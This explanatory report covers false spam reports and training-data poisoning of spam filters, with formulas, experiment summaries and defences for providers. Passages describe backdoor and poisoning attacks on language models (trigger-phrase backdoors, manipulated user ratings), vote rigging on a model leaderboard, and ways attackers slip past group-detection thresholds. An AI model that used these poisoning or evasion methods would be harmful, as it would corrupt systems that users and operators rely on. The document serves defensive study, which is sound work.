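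War and OBN both described the Vietnamese network's trick. They took an Instagram account that already had a verification badge, gave it the target's name, photograph and profile text, and reported the target for impersonation. War claimed a single report was enough. If so, limiting the number of reports per user or searching for accounts that report together would not have helped. The weakness was that Instagram treated the badge as evidence of who was genuine.

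Attackers in 2026 have used copyright complaints in a similar way, with extortion as a further motive. *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* (Bradbury, 2026) describes scammers who get accounts suspended by filing fraudulent complaints, then ask the owners for money to withdraw them. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Silencing Journalists Online* warns of impostor accounts and fake copyright complaints against reporters and activists.

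Two statements from 2026 about Albania are not firm evidence of mass reporting. The European Federation of Journalists' *Social media platforms must protect media and public-interest accounts from coordinated manipulation* (2026) calls on platforms to protect Albanian media. Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania's Flamingo Revolution* reports attacks on dozens of activists and civic groups that cut hundreds of thousands of people off from information about protests. "Coordinated manipulation" can include false reports, but it can also mean floods of fake followers or comments.

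### Penalties and retraining

In the Vietnamese case and the sales of bans, the attackers wanted the platform to remove a particular account. None of these examples of mass reporting shows that a platform trained a classifier on the false reports and then began to misjudge other people's posts. An email operator has to consider both effects, because one spam report can harm the reported sender and also cause the filter to misjudge other people's mail.

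When a false report triggers a penalty, the victim is known and can appeal, and the operator can reverse the damage by lifting the penalty. When a false report becomes a training label, it can also harm senders the attacker never targeted. If attackers report a charity's newsletter and the provider retrains on those reports, the filter may learn to treat the link domain of the charity's mailing company as a sign of spam. Other charities that use the company may then lose readers without knowing why, and lifting the penalty on the first charity won't help them.

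Laufer and Grupen (2022), in *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing*, divide deceptive reports by their intended victim. Weaponized reports are meant to harm a person, and they give the example of swatting, in which a caller invents a serious crime so that armed police go to someone's home. Poison reports are meant to harm the reporting system by planting falsehoods that make true reports harder to recognise. In email the two can overlap. A shopkeeper who reports a rival's newsletter as spam wants only to hurt the rival, but the report also poisons the filter if the provider uses it for training. An operator who judges reports by the attacker's likely aim could therefore lift the rival's penalty but leave the false labels in the training data.

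Laufer and Grupen also analysed 5,164 logs of calls made in 2017 to VOICE, a US government hotline for victims of crimes by immigrants, which opponents had flooded with false calls. Many callers talked about UFOs or played music, and grouping the logs by topic was enough to pick out much of the spam. That method would not work on spam reports in email, because a false report is a click on a real newsletter, identical to an honest subscriber's click. The operator has to look at who clicked and when.

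Bursztein's main advice is not to let user reports trigger penalties directly. The operator should first assess whether the reports are authentic and then combine them with other signals. For a newsletter, those signals could include how many other subscribers open it and whether the complaints come from accounts that joined the list at about the same time. These checks delay action against real spammers, so the operator might slow a suspicious sender's mail immediately and impose longer penalties only after the complaints pass the authenticity check.

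### The evidence from email

The case for taking this attack seriously in email is mostly inference. Providers publish complaint limits that a small group of accounts could reach, anyone can join an open mailing list, and people have paid to get innocent accounts banned on another service. The attack is therefore feasible, but these facts don't show how often people try it or how often it fools a provider. The evidence for false "not spam" reports is much better, since it includes voting records from a large provider and attempts Google saw on Gmail.

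Part of the difference may be real, because spammers can earn money from every message they get delivered, while a shop may gain no extra customers by getting a rival's newsletter blocked. But false spam reports are also harder for outsiders to notice. A jump in complaints usually comes from a dull issue or an old mailing list, so a publisher whose complaint rate rises from 0.08 to 0.38 percent will probably suspect those causes before an attack.

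Yahoo and Outlook.com send enrolled publishers copies of reported messages, which publishers can often use to work out which subscribers complained. If most of those subscribers joined in the same week and had never clicked on anything, the publisher can reasonably suspect an attack. Gmail's dashboard gives only a complaint rate for each campaign, so the publisher would have to rely on Google to notice an attack there.

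## Estimating how many false reports move a filter

For campaign signatures and complaint rates, an operator can estimate the exposure by counting the reports needed to cross a threshold. Exposure through training data is harder to estimate because the effect of a false label depends on what else the filter has learned from. Following a single word through a simple filter shows which factors determine that effect.

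### One word's score

SpamBayes is an open-source filter that learns from labelled messages. It gives every word a score from 0 (typical of legitimate mail) to 1 (typical of spam). Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, give the basic score of a word w as

P(w) = (N_S(w) ÷ N_S) / (N_S(w) ÷ N_S + N_H(w) ÷ N_H).

- N_S is the number of training messages labelled "spam".
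- N_H is the number labelled "not spam". The H stands for "ham", a common name for legitimate mail.
- N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages that contain the word.

Suppose the training data holds 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and "refinance" appears in 200 of the spam messages and 2 of the legitimate ones. These are shares of 0.2 and 0.002, so the word's score is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.002), or 0.990. A spammer then adds 200 more spam messages containing the word to the training data, labeled "not spam". N_H rises to 1,200 and N_H(w) to 202, so the second share is now 202/1,200, or about 0.168. The score falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.168), or 0.543.

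| False "not spam" labels | Score of the word | Effect in SpamBayes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | Strong evidence of spam |
| 50 | 0.80 | Evidence of spam |
| 100 | 0.68 | Weak evidence of spam |
| 152 | just under 0.6 | Ignored |
| 200 | 0.543 | Ignored |
| 426 | just under 0.4 | Weak evidence of legitimate mail |

SpamBayes judges a message by at most 150 words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5. It ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6, so the spammer needs only 152 false labels to stop the word from counting as evidence of spam.

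Making words neutral can be enough to get spam delivered. SpamBayes combines the word scores into a message score, also from 0 to 1, using Fisher's method, a statistical test for pooling independent evidence. By default, it classifies messages that score up to 0.15 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure". A message with twelve words at 0.99 and five at 0.10 scores 0.96, which makes it spam. If false labels push the twelve words into the ignored range, only the other five count, and the message score drops to about 0.005. Each falsely labelled message affects every word in it, so the spammer can work on all twelve words at once.

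SpamBayes also smooths the scores of words it has rarely seen:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w)).

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score assumed for an unknown word, and s sets how much that assumption counts. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, a word seen in a single spam message scores 0.75 instead of 1. Smoothing reduces the effect of the first few false labels but doesn't protect against hundreds. It barely changes the score of "refinance", which appears in 402 messages after the attack.

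A bigger training set may not help either. Suppose it holds a million spam messages and a million legitimate ones, and a link domain appears in 200 of the spam messages and 2 of the legitimate ones. Then 132 false labels would bring the domain's score below 0.6, slightly fewer than "refinance" needed. Honest labels on messages that contain the domain protect its score, and labels on other mail have little effect on it.

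For any feature that appears in a small share of mail, an operator can estimate the number of false "not spam" labels needed to reach 0.6 as

k ≈ ⅔ · N_S(w) · (N_H ÷ N_S) − N_H(w).

If the training data is half spam and half legitimate mail, this comes to about two false labels for every three honest spam labels.

### The shortage of honest not-spam reports

If a provider trains on raw reports, N_H ÷ N_S is dangerously small because users send few not-spam reports. Zheleva and colleagues' sample averaged about 1.5 million spam reports a day and only 30,000 not-spam reports. If one day's reports were the whole training set, a domain with 200 honest spam labels and no not-spam labels would drop below 0.6 after three false not-spam labels, because three out of about 30,000 is nearly as large a share as 200 out of 1.5 million.

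A provider can reduce this risk by adding ordinary delivered mail to the legitimate side. If it added enough to balance the two sides and none of that mail contained the domain, the spammer would need about 134 false labels instead of three.

The same number of false reports would make up a much larger share of a day's not-spam reports than of its spam reports. Microsoft alleged up to 200,000 false not-spam clicks a day at Hotmail. Added to the 30,000 not-spam reports in the sample, they would make up 87 percent of the total. The same number of false spam reports would make up only 12 percent of all spam reports. These figures come from different providers, and the 30,000 covers only a sample of one provider's reports, so 87 percent is not an estimate for Hotmail or any other service. An operator would need to redo the calculation with the service's own counts to get an estimate.

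Daily totals can also make a single campaign look better protected than it is. The sample's 1.5 million spam reports covered about 6,800 signatures, an average of roughly 220 each. But the roughly 800 signatures that were clearly spam had only about 15,000 reports, an average of about 19 each. If a link appears only in a campaign with 19 honest spam labels, 13 false not-spam labels are enough to neutralise the link, even when the training data is balanced.

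Zheleva and colleagues point out that the scarcity of honest not-spam reports also makes it harder to build a system that recognises them. Not-spam reports are the kind that spammers most want to fake.

A legitimate sender is harder to attack if it has honest not-spam labels. In a training set made up of one day's reports from the sample, an attacker would need about 1,500 false spam labels to push a domain with 20 honest not-spam labels above 0.6. But users can report mail as not spam only if it is in the spam folder, so a newsletter that has always reached the inbox may have no honest labels to protect it unless the provider also trains on delivered mail that nobody reported.

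### The SpamBayes attacks

Nelson and colleagues tested poisoning on SpamBayes itself, using a public collection of email. They assumed that an organisation trains one filter on everybody's mail and retrains it regularly, perhaps every week. An attacker sends the organisation messages full of words that often appear in legitimate mail. The organisation labels the messages as spam, so the filter starts to treat these words as signs of spam.

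Nelson and colleagues tested a dictionary attack, in which each message contained a huge list of words. The more damaging of their two lists held the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. They added 101 messages containing this list to a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. The attacker controlled only 1 percent of the training mail, but the filter misclassified 36 percent of legitimate messages, which the researchers considered bad enough to make it unusable.

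The word-score formula explains why so few messages did so much damage. A word that appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages scores 0.09. After 101 attack messages containing that word, it scores 0.68. The same messages raise the scores of thousands of other words.

However, when attack messages make up 1 percent of the mail, they contain far more than 1 percent of the words. At 204 attack messages, or 2 percent, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. Justin Mason, who created the SpamAssassin filter, saw this problem when the study came out. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, he wondered how big the attack messages had to be and suggested limiting the number of words the filter learns from each one (Mason, 2008).

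Mason also doubted that the threat was real. Researchers had described a very similar attack in 2004, and he had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. This is only one developer's experience, but spammers also have little incentive to try the attack. Nelson and colleagues argued that users would turn off a ruined filter and then see more spam. The attacker would benefit only indirectly, and rival spammers would benefit just as much.

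In a focused attack, the attacker wants to block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sends spam containing words that the message is likely to use. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target messages, using a clean inbox of 5,000 messages and 300 attack messages. When the attacker guessed 30 percent of a target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60 percent of the targets. A well-informed attacker could remove the target from the inbox 90 percent of the time. When the attacker sent only 100 messages and guessed half the words, the filter misclassified the target 32 percent of the time. The paper describes the 300 messages as 16 percent of the original training mail, but 300 is 6 percent of 5,000.

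The attackers in Nelson and colleagues' experiments wrote messages but did not choose the labels, which were always "spam", whereas a false reporter chooses the label and may have no control over the message. Spammers who report their own mail as "not spam" control both, so they have more power than these attackers. Nelson and colleagues expected attack messages labelled as legitimate to be more powerful, but did not test them.

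A shopkeeper who reports a rival's newsletter can't add a dictionary's worth of words to it, so the 1 percent figure does not apply. The focused attack is a better comparison because newsletters tend to reuse the same template, links and company name. Reporting one issue therefore resembles a focused attack in which the attacker has guessed many of the next issue's words.

### Blocking election mail

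In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning* (2017), Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz applied a focused attack to Helios, an online voting system. Helios emails each voter a password, so a voter who never sees the email cannot vote.

They built 50 attack messages of 115 words each by alternating words from Helios's standard emails with words typical of spam. They trained Bogofilter, a filter similar to SpamBayes, on 11,000 messages, then added the attack messages one at a time. After each one, they checked the spam ratings of 12 genuine Helios emails from four made-up elections. The ratings rose sharply after a few attack messages. Even with their full training collection, fewer than 50 attack messages were sometimes enough to push a genuine election email over Bogofilter's 99 percent spam threshold.

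The number is probably so low because the training mail came mostly from employees of the energy company Enron, who had little reason to write about Helios ballots. Few honestly labeled emails contained the words in the election emails, so there was little to offset the false reports. This fits Jonker and colleagues' finding that the attack's effectiveness depended on the size of the training set, since a larger set is more likely to contain some of those words.

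The experiment assumed that the victim marks every attack message as spam. Bogofilter can add its own verdicts to its training data, in which case the victim doesn't have to do anything. For a large webmail service, Jonker and colleagues described a simpler method, in which the attacker opens an account, sends the messages to it and reports them as spam. They did not test this on Gmail because they feared blocking mail from real elections. The experiment therefore shows that a small number of "spam" labels can hide a rare kind of message from one user, but not how many it would take to do this on a shared filter with millions of reporters.

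### Kaspersky's test of its own filter

The security company Kaspersky tested a more modern classifier with much more poison. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes the target, DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious messages while the company updates its other filters. The network examines the order of a message's technical headers, its ID and the name of the mail program.

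Kaspersky's staff simulated an attacker who wanted DeepQuarantine to hold back all mail from a rival company. They created headers that resembled the company's, added them to the training data as spam, and retrained the model with different amounts of poison. When more than 5 percent of the training data was poisoned, the model strongly tended to quarantine the company's genuine mail. With 100 million training messages, that would mean more than 5 million poisoned ones, which Kaspersky thought it would probably detect through monitoring.

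A second attack needed far fewer poisoned messages. Some mail programs include the time in the message ID, so the staff gave the poisoned messages a timestamp matching the day the new model would be released. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the training messages was enough to make the model more likely to classify the company's mail as spam on that day. In a training set of 100 million messages, that would be 100,000 poisoned ones. This is a backdoor, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a particular marker, here the timestamp, is present.

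Both attacks barely changed the usual quality measures, precision (the share of messages flagged as spam that really were spam) and recall (the share of spam that the model flagged). One reason is that the test data contained the same proportion of poisoned messages as the training data, also labelled as spam, so flagging them counted as correct.

DeepQuarantine's labels come from Kaspersky's anti-spam engine, so the attacker has to send messages that the engine will recognise as spam. Ignoring user reports does not prevent this attack. *Trust under siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness in malware detection, where attackers alter harmless software so that antivirus programs label it malicious, and other detectors then learn from those labels.

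The 0.1 percent figure applies at most to spammers who report their own mail, since they can put any marker in it. Someone who reports another person's newsletter cannot add a timestamp to it, so the 5 percent figure is the closer comparison. Even that figure is uncertain, because Kaspersky tested one company's headers on one model.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Other researchers change only the labels on messages or images, as a false reporter does. Few of the recent experiments use email, but they show that which labels are changed can matter more than how many.

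*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested the effect of flipping labels without a particular target. With 5 percent of the labels wrong, logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, lost 2.4 percentage points of accuracy at recognising handwritten digits. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was much less sensitive to the wrong labels.

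*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tested a targeted attack on a classifier that recognises vehicles by their sound. The attack relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, which was 0.5 percent of the training data but about one in six of the truck recordings. The classifier then mistook 95.7 percent of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 percent.

The damage barely showed in overall accuracy because trucks made up only about 3 percent of the examples. If a group makes up a share β of the test data, misclassifying the whole group lowers overall accuracy by at most β. Likewise, if a newsletter accounts for one in every 10,000 emails, the filter could send every copy to spam and lose at most 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

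*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) examines the smallest number of labels an attacker must change to get one particular item misclassified. The researchers proved that finding the exact number is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large dataset. Their program therefore calculates a lower and an upper bound. In one case, changing two labels among more than a thousand was enough to make the classifier read a handwritten 0 as a 4.

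Across 15 versions of public datasets, the average upper bound ranged from 1 to 31 percent of the training labels. For text, it ranged from about 3 percent for student essays to about 25 percent for film reviews. A high figure does not prove that a classifier is safe, because Gupta and colleagues also count labels that the classifier would get wrong without any attack. The attack can also fail when the figure is low. After the researchers changed the suggested labels in the essay data and retrained the classifier, it made the desired mistake only about one time in five.

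These calculations assume that the attacker can change any label in the training set. A false reporter can label only the mail that reaches the accounts they control, so a real attack may need more labels than the best possible attack.

There is less evidence on spam itself. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate significantly reduced a filter's ability to detect spam, but the survey doesn't give the fraction. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes attacks on a text-message spam filter trained on 979 messages, in which the attacker deletes or copies a handful of messages to change the weight of one word. False reporters can't delete other people's labels, but if 50 accounts report the same newsletter, they add 50 copies of it to the training data unless the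 provider removes duplicates.

Language models used as classifiers are also vulnerable to false labels. RoBERTa, a language model often used to classify text, lost accuracy on film reviews when researchers changed the labels of the most influential training examples, according to *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025). An outsider attacking an email provider would not know the data well enough to find those examples.

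### Poisoned language models

Two 2025 papers tested whether more clean training data weakens a poisoning attack on large language models, which learn to generate text from enormous amounts of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), on text that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. For the largest model, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

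Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

The SpamBayes formula gives a similar result for a word that never appears in honest mail. If a spammer invents a word and gets ten messages containing it labelled "not spam", P(w) is zero. With the smoothing values used earlier, the word's final score is 0.5/11, or about 0.045, however large the training set is. One such word would not get a message full of spam words past the filter, but the spammer can invent dozens. The advantage may not last, because recipients will report the messages once the spammer uses the words in a real campaign, adding honest spam labels for those words.

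The absolute number of poisoned examples therefore matters for spam filters too, when the marker doesn't appear in honest mail. The figure of 250 comes from one kind of trigger in models that generate text, so it doesn't carry over to spam filters. Those attackers also wrote the poisoned documents themselves, whereas someone reporting a newsletter can't write its contents.

In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is an ordinary chatbot user who can only write prompts and rate the answers. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and make a true statement on heads or a false one on tails, then gives a positive rating whenever the false statement appears. The provider later trains the model on users' ratings.

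In a simulation with false financial news, adding 100 poisoned examples to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the share of multiple-choice tests in which the model chose the false statement from 34 to 73 percent. The attack had much less effect on answers to open questions. In a preliminary test where half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16 percent of the answers were false. But with 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model used an insecure code pattern in 60 percent of its answers to open coding tasks.

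A spam filter is closer to the multiple-choice test, because it always picks from a short list of labels. But the ordinary ratings in the simulation concerned other subjects, so they did not contradict the false news. Hillel and colleagues think this is why adding more of them had so little effect. A large spam campaign draws honest spam reports that contradict the false not-spam reports. A newsletter in the inbox may have no honest reports to contradict false spam reports, so the result is more worrying for newsletters than for ordinary spam.

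### Measuring the exposure of a particular filter

None of these experiments gives a percentage that an operator can adopt as a safe limit. The operator can measure the service's own exposure instead:

1. Choose some likely targets, including a spam campaign with few reports and a small newsletter. For each one, count the honest "spam" and "not spam" labels on messages that share its link domain or other distinctive features.
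2. Use the formula for k to get a first estimate for the spam campaign. For the newsletter, swap the roles of spam and legitimate mail. The formula describes a SpamBayes-style filter, so for other classifiers it only suggests where to start.
3. Add that number of false labels to a copy of the training data, retrain, and check how the filter now treats genuine messages from the target. Repeat with half and twice as many. Check the labels on the test messages by hand, since test data built from user reports may contain the same false labels as the training data.
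4. Convert the labels into accounts. If the provider accepts one label per account for each message, 130 false labels on one mailing require 130 accounts. If an attacker can report ten issues of a newsletter from each account, 13 accounts may be enough.

How quickly an attacker must submit false reports depends on how long the provider keeps labels. If it keeps them for a year, the attacker can spread 130 reports over that time, at fewer than three a week. If labels expire after a month, the attacker has to submit all 130 within that month and keep replacing them. But honest labels expire too, so a newsletter published four times a year could lose all of its protection between issues.

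## Finding accounts that report together

Honest users also press "not spam" on spam, so an operator has to compare accounts to find coordinated reporting. Most published methods come from social networks, which have long dealt with fake likes and followers.

*Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a survey of research on online manipulation, describes the usual method. The analyst draws a graph that connects each account to everything it acted on, then converts it into a graph that directly connects accounts that acted alike. This method assumes that legitimate users behave differently from one another online.

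### Which records to keep

SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook used to find groups of malicious accounts, reduces each action to an account, a time, and a "constraint", meaning something the attacker can't easily vary. As Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, explain, the constraint can be the target of the action or the IP address it came from. For email reports, the equivalent records are:

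- the account, its creation date, and the time and type of each report
- the campaign signature of the reported message, its sender and its link domains
- the IP address, browser and login cookie behind each report
- every account that received the message, including those that didn't report it

The delivery records are easy to overlook because they contain no reports. Without them, an operator can't tell whether two accounts that reported the same five messages had received only those five or five hundred.

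### Linking and grouping the accounts

Cao and colleagues believed their approach would also work for web email, though they tested it only on Facebook and Instagram. Adapted to not-spam reports, it would work like this:

1. Analyse not-spam reports separately from spam reports. An attacker may use an account for only one kind of action, and mixing in its other activity hides the pattern.
2. Count a match whenever two accounts report the same campaign within a fixed time of each other, such as an hour.
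3. After a week, calculate each pair's Jaccard similarity, which is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct reports the two accounts made between them.
4. Discard every pair below a chosen similarity.
5. Put accounts in the same group if a chain of the remaining pairs connects them.
6. Set aside groups that are too small to be convincing.

Suppose one account reports ten campaigns as not spam, another reports twelve, and eight of those reports match. Their similarity is 8/(10 + 12 − 8), or 0.57. Two ordinary users who make three and four reports, with one match, have a similarity of 1/6, or 0.17. A threshold of 0.5 would link the first pair but not the second. Facebook kept its own thresholds secret.

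An operator can't compare every pair of accounts, because a hundred million reporters form about 5,000 trillion pairs. SynchroTrap compares only accounts that share a target or an IP address, so a campaign with 10,000 reporters needs about 50 million comparisons.

If account A resembles B, and B resembles C, step 5 puts all three in one group even if A and C have nothing in common. A busy honest account can therefore link two unrelated groups or end up in a malicious one. Before acting on a group, an operator should check how many of its other members each account resembles.

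In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 large campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and confirmed that over 99 percent of the accounts were malicious. At least 70 percent of the accounts had escaped the company's other detectors, which looked for abrupt changes in activity. These results are strong, but nobody knows how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

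Facebook's staff ignored groups of fewer than about 200 accounts, because almost all the members of larger groups turned out to be malicious. That minimum would be too high for some attacks on email, since fewer than 200 false reports can neutralise a link domain or push a small newsletter over Gmail's complaint limit. An operator could vary the minimum group size by target and have staff check small groups that report small senders.

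### Accounts that vote but send nothing

Ramachandran and colleagues also clustered accounts to detect vote gaming. They needed a new detector because earlier ones looked for accounts that send spam. The detector in *BotGraph*, for example, looks for IP addresses shared by large numbers of spamming accounts, according to Cao and colleagues.

SpamTracker, another system in Ramachandran's thesis, groups senders by the domains they write to. A spammer's computers tend to work from related lists, so their recipients overlap in a way that ordinary senders' recipients don't. But an account that only clicks "not spam" sends no mail to compare, so it may never appear in SpamTracker's data, even if it marks every campaign from the detected senders as "not spam".

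Ramachandran and colleagues therefore modelled the voting itself and developed a clustering method that could handle a large provider's data. The method found the 1.1 million suspect accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17 percent. They described it as nearly ten times more effective than the clustering methods then used to find spamming accounts. If they meant the number of accounts found, the older methods would have found roughly 110,000.

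Operators should cluster accounts by the reports they file, because even an excellent detector for outgoing spam can miss a million accounts that are corrupting the provider's filter with false reports.

### How many flagged accounts are honest

A false positive rate of 0.17 percent normally means that the detector flags 17 of every 10,000 honest accounts. The share of flagged accounts that are honest is a different figure, which also depends on how many bad accounts there are.

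Suppose a service has 100 million reporters, 1 percent of them bad, and its detector catches 80 percent of the bad ones. It flags 800,000 bad accounts, along with 0.17 percent of the 99 million honest ones, or 168,300. About 17 percent of the flagged accounts are then honest. If bad accounts are rarer, the same detector does much worse:

| Bad accounts among reporters | Bad accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Honest share of flagged accounts |
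|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800,000 | 168,300 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | 169,830 | 68% |
| 0.01% | 8,000 | 169,983 | 96% |

Catching more of the bad accounts barely reduces the share of flagged accounts that are honest. In the first row, that share would still be 14 percent even if the detector caught every bad account. Reducing the false positive rate to a tenth of its current value, or 0.017 percent, would bring the share down to about 2 percent.

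The figure of over 99 percent for SynchroTrap is a different measure, precision, which is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious. At 99 percent precision, two million flagged accounts would include about 20,000 honest ones. Precision can fall when an operator moves a detector to a service with fewer attackers, so each service has to measure it by checking a random sample of the accounts it flags.

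### What to do with a group

Closing all the flagged accounts would seriously harm the 168,300 honest users among them. Ignoring those users' reports for a few weeks would barely affect them, so the first step should be to ignore reports from all the flagged accounts.

Facebook undid the suspicious actions, sent the photos and other material for checking, and made the accounts' users solve CAPTCHAs. To protect the owners of hijacked accounts, it undid only actions that matched those of the other accounts in the group. It caught between 5 and 15 percent of the accounts a second time, partly because attackers or the real owners had passed the challenge, so a solved CAPTCHA is weak evidence that an account is safe.

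Another Facebook system had harsher penalties. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) reports that Facebook removed part of the past month's likes from the accounts it caught and blocked them from liking anything for the next month. An email provider could do something similar without telling the attacker. The spam button would still move messages between folders in the user's own mailbox, but the provider would ignore the report everywhere else or give it less weight.

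The provider has to remove a cancelled report from the training data, the campaign's score and the sender's complaint rate. Often the damage will already have begun, because a spam campaign can end within an afternoon, while SynchroTrap's weekly grouping took about 15 hours on top of daily jobs that took a few hours each. But once the system has found a group, the provider can use the group's IP addresses and browser cookies to recognise its next attack almost immediately.

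SynchroTrap also treats whatever a group acted on as possibly abusive, which makes sense for a Facebook page with thousands of fake likes. In email, this makes sense only for false not-spam reports, where the group's common target is probably the attacker's own mail. When a group sends false spam reports, the target is the victim. Even with not-spam reports, a provider shouldn't penalise the sender automatically, because someone could frame a rival by having obvious bots report the rival's newsletter as not spam.

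### What detection adds to the attacker's costs

CopyCatch looks for what Beutel and colleagues call lockstep behaviour, in which at least n users like the same m pages and all the likes for each page fall within a limited time. The times for different pages can be months apart. A relaxed version also catches accounts that skip some of the pages.

Beutel and colleagues illustrate the effect with limits of 20 users, five pages and one week, which are not Facebook's real settings. An attacker with 1,000 accounts can have all of them like four pages without being caught, but at most 19 can like any further page in the same week. Across ten pages, the attacker gets 4,114 likes at once instead of 10,000. Waiting a few months doesn't help, because the accounts' earlier likes still count towards the pattern.

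Applying the same rule to email would stop a spammer from using the same set of accounts for every campaign. Without group detection, a spammer who wants 1,000 false not-spam reports on each of 50 campaigns needs only 1,000 accounts. If each set can serve only four campaigns and the spammer then replaces the whole set, the attack takes 13 sets, or 13,000 accounts. A spammer who rotates accounts more cleverly might need fewer.

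How much this raises the spammer's costs depends on the price of an account. At the $15 per thousand that Microsoft alleged in 2010, the bill rises from $15 to $195. If each account cost a dollar, it would rise from $1,000 to $13,000. Cao and colleagues cite a survey of underground markets in which Gmail accounts cost more than those from Yahoo, Hotmail or AOL. Attackers can also obtain accounts in large numbers. *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship* describes an attacker who obtained 25,860 fraudulent Twitter accounts through a commercial market for spam services and used them to disrupt discussion of a Russian election.

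*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a formula for such costs. The study concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. In simulations with real voting records, an attacker who could recognise a model's answers needed roughly a thousand votes to change its place in the ranking. The cost of an attack with N actions is

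cost = ⌈N ÷ m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of preparation.

Here m is the number of actions each account can take, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With no defences, one account could take every action in the attack, which would cost about $440, nearly all of it for software to recognise the model. Requiring a login with a verified email address or phone number raises the cost per account. Rate limits reduce m, and CAPTCHAs raise the cost per action.

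In email, a provider that accepts one report per account for each message already has an m of 1 for any single mailing, so a daily limit helps only by making it harder to use the same account for several campaigns. The study suggests setting the limit at the median for honest users, but most email users report so rarely that the median might be zero. A limit that only the busiest one percent of honest reporters ever reach would be more sensible.

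A login requirement and a rate limit don't stop an attacker who can afford enough accounts. The researchers concede that it would be almost impossible to stop a rich attacker from hiring many real people. The organisers of Chatbot Arena said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking, so the $440 figure is an estimate from a simulation.

The study also tested a way to identify individual attackers. It calculates how likely a user's votes would be for someone with the usual preferences, then flags the user if fewer than 1 percent of simulated honest users have votes that unlikely. This worked against attackers who voted at random when the target model wasn't involved, but failed when they copied the public ranking in those votes. It also flags about 1 percent of honest users by design, which would be 990,000 people in the example with 100 million reporters.

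To catch users who copy its ranking, the site could publish a slightly altered version and look for those who follow its errors. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the ranking less useful to everyone else. An email provider has an advantage because it doesn't have to publish what its typical user reports.

A vote on Chatbot Arena can also raise or lower the score of a model that wasn't in the contest, because the site calculates all its scores together. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) exploited this in a simulation and improved a target model's rank with only hundreds of votes. Voting only in the target's own contests could take more than 10,000 interactions to raise it one place, because the target appears in about 1 percent of contests.

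False reports on several mailings can also change the weight that a trained spam filter gives to a link domain found in all the mailings, even if no two accounts reported the same one. An operator should therefore look for accounts that reported the same link domains and senders, as well as the same campaign signatures.

### Slow attackers

An attacker can avoid matches by spreading reports over a longer period. Cao and colleagues proved that only a limited number of accounts can act on one target in a week without two of them having timetables similar enough for SynchroTrap to match. But with one-hour windows, of which there are 168 in a week, their formula gives a limit of more than 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to be useful to an operator. The real limit may be far lower.

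With day-long windows, the same formula allows only 35 accounts. But more honest users match by chance when windows are wider. An operator can run both versions and require much higher similarity for the wide windows.

Waiting is a bigger disadvantage for spammers than for people who attack newsletters. A false not-spam report has to arrive while the spam campaign is still running, and 19 of them will do little against hundreds of honest spam reports. A newsletter may run for years, and 19 spam reports in a day would put a newsletter with 10,000 inbox deliveries well above Google's 0.1 percent target.

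CopyCatch would miss this attack if it counted the newsletter as a single target, since its example rule requires five targets. Counting each issue as a separate target would help if the same accounts keep reporting the newsletter. If the attacker uses new accounts for every issue, no group repeats, and the operator would have to look for something else the accounts share, such as when they subscribed.

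### Hijacked accounts with honest histories

A big advantage of grouping accounts over judging them one at a time is that it doesn't depend on their history. Facebook's staff examined 22 groups that CopyCatch had found and concluded that all of them had used deceit. Only five consisted of fake accounts. In the other 17, attackers had acted through real users' accounts, using malicious software, stolen passwords or tricks.

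Thirteen of those 17 groups came from malicious browser extensions, small programs that people add to their browsers. An extension can act from the user's computer while the user is logged in. The IP address, device and cookie all look normal, so a check for logins from unfamiliar places would not catch it.

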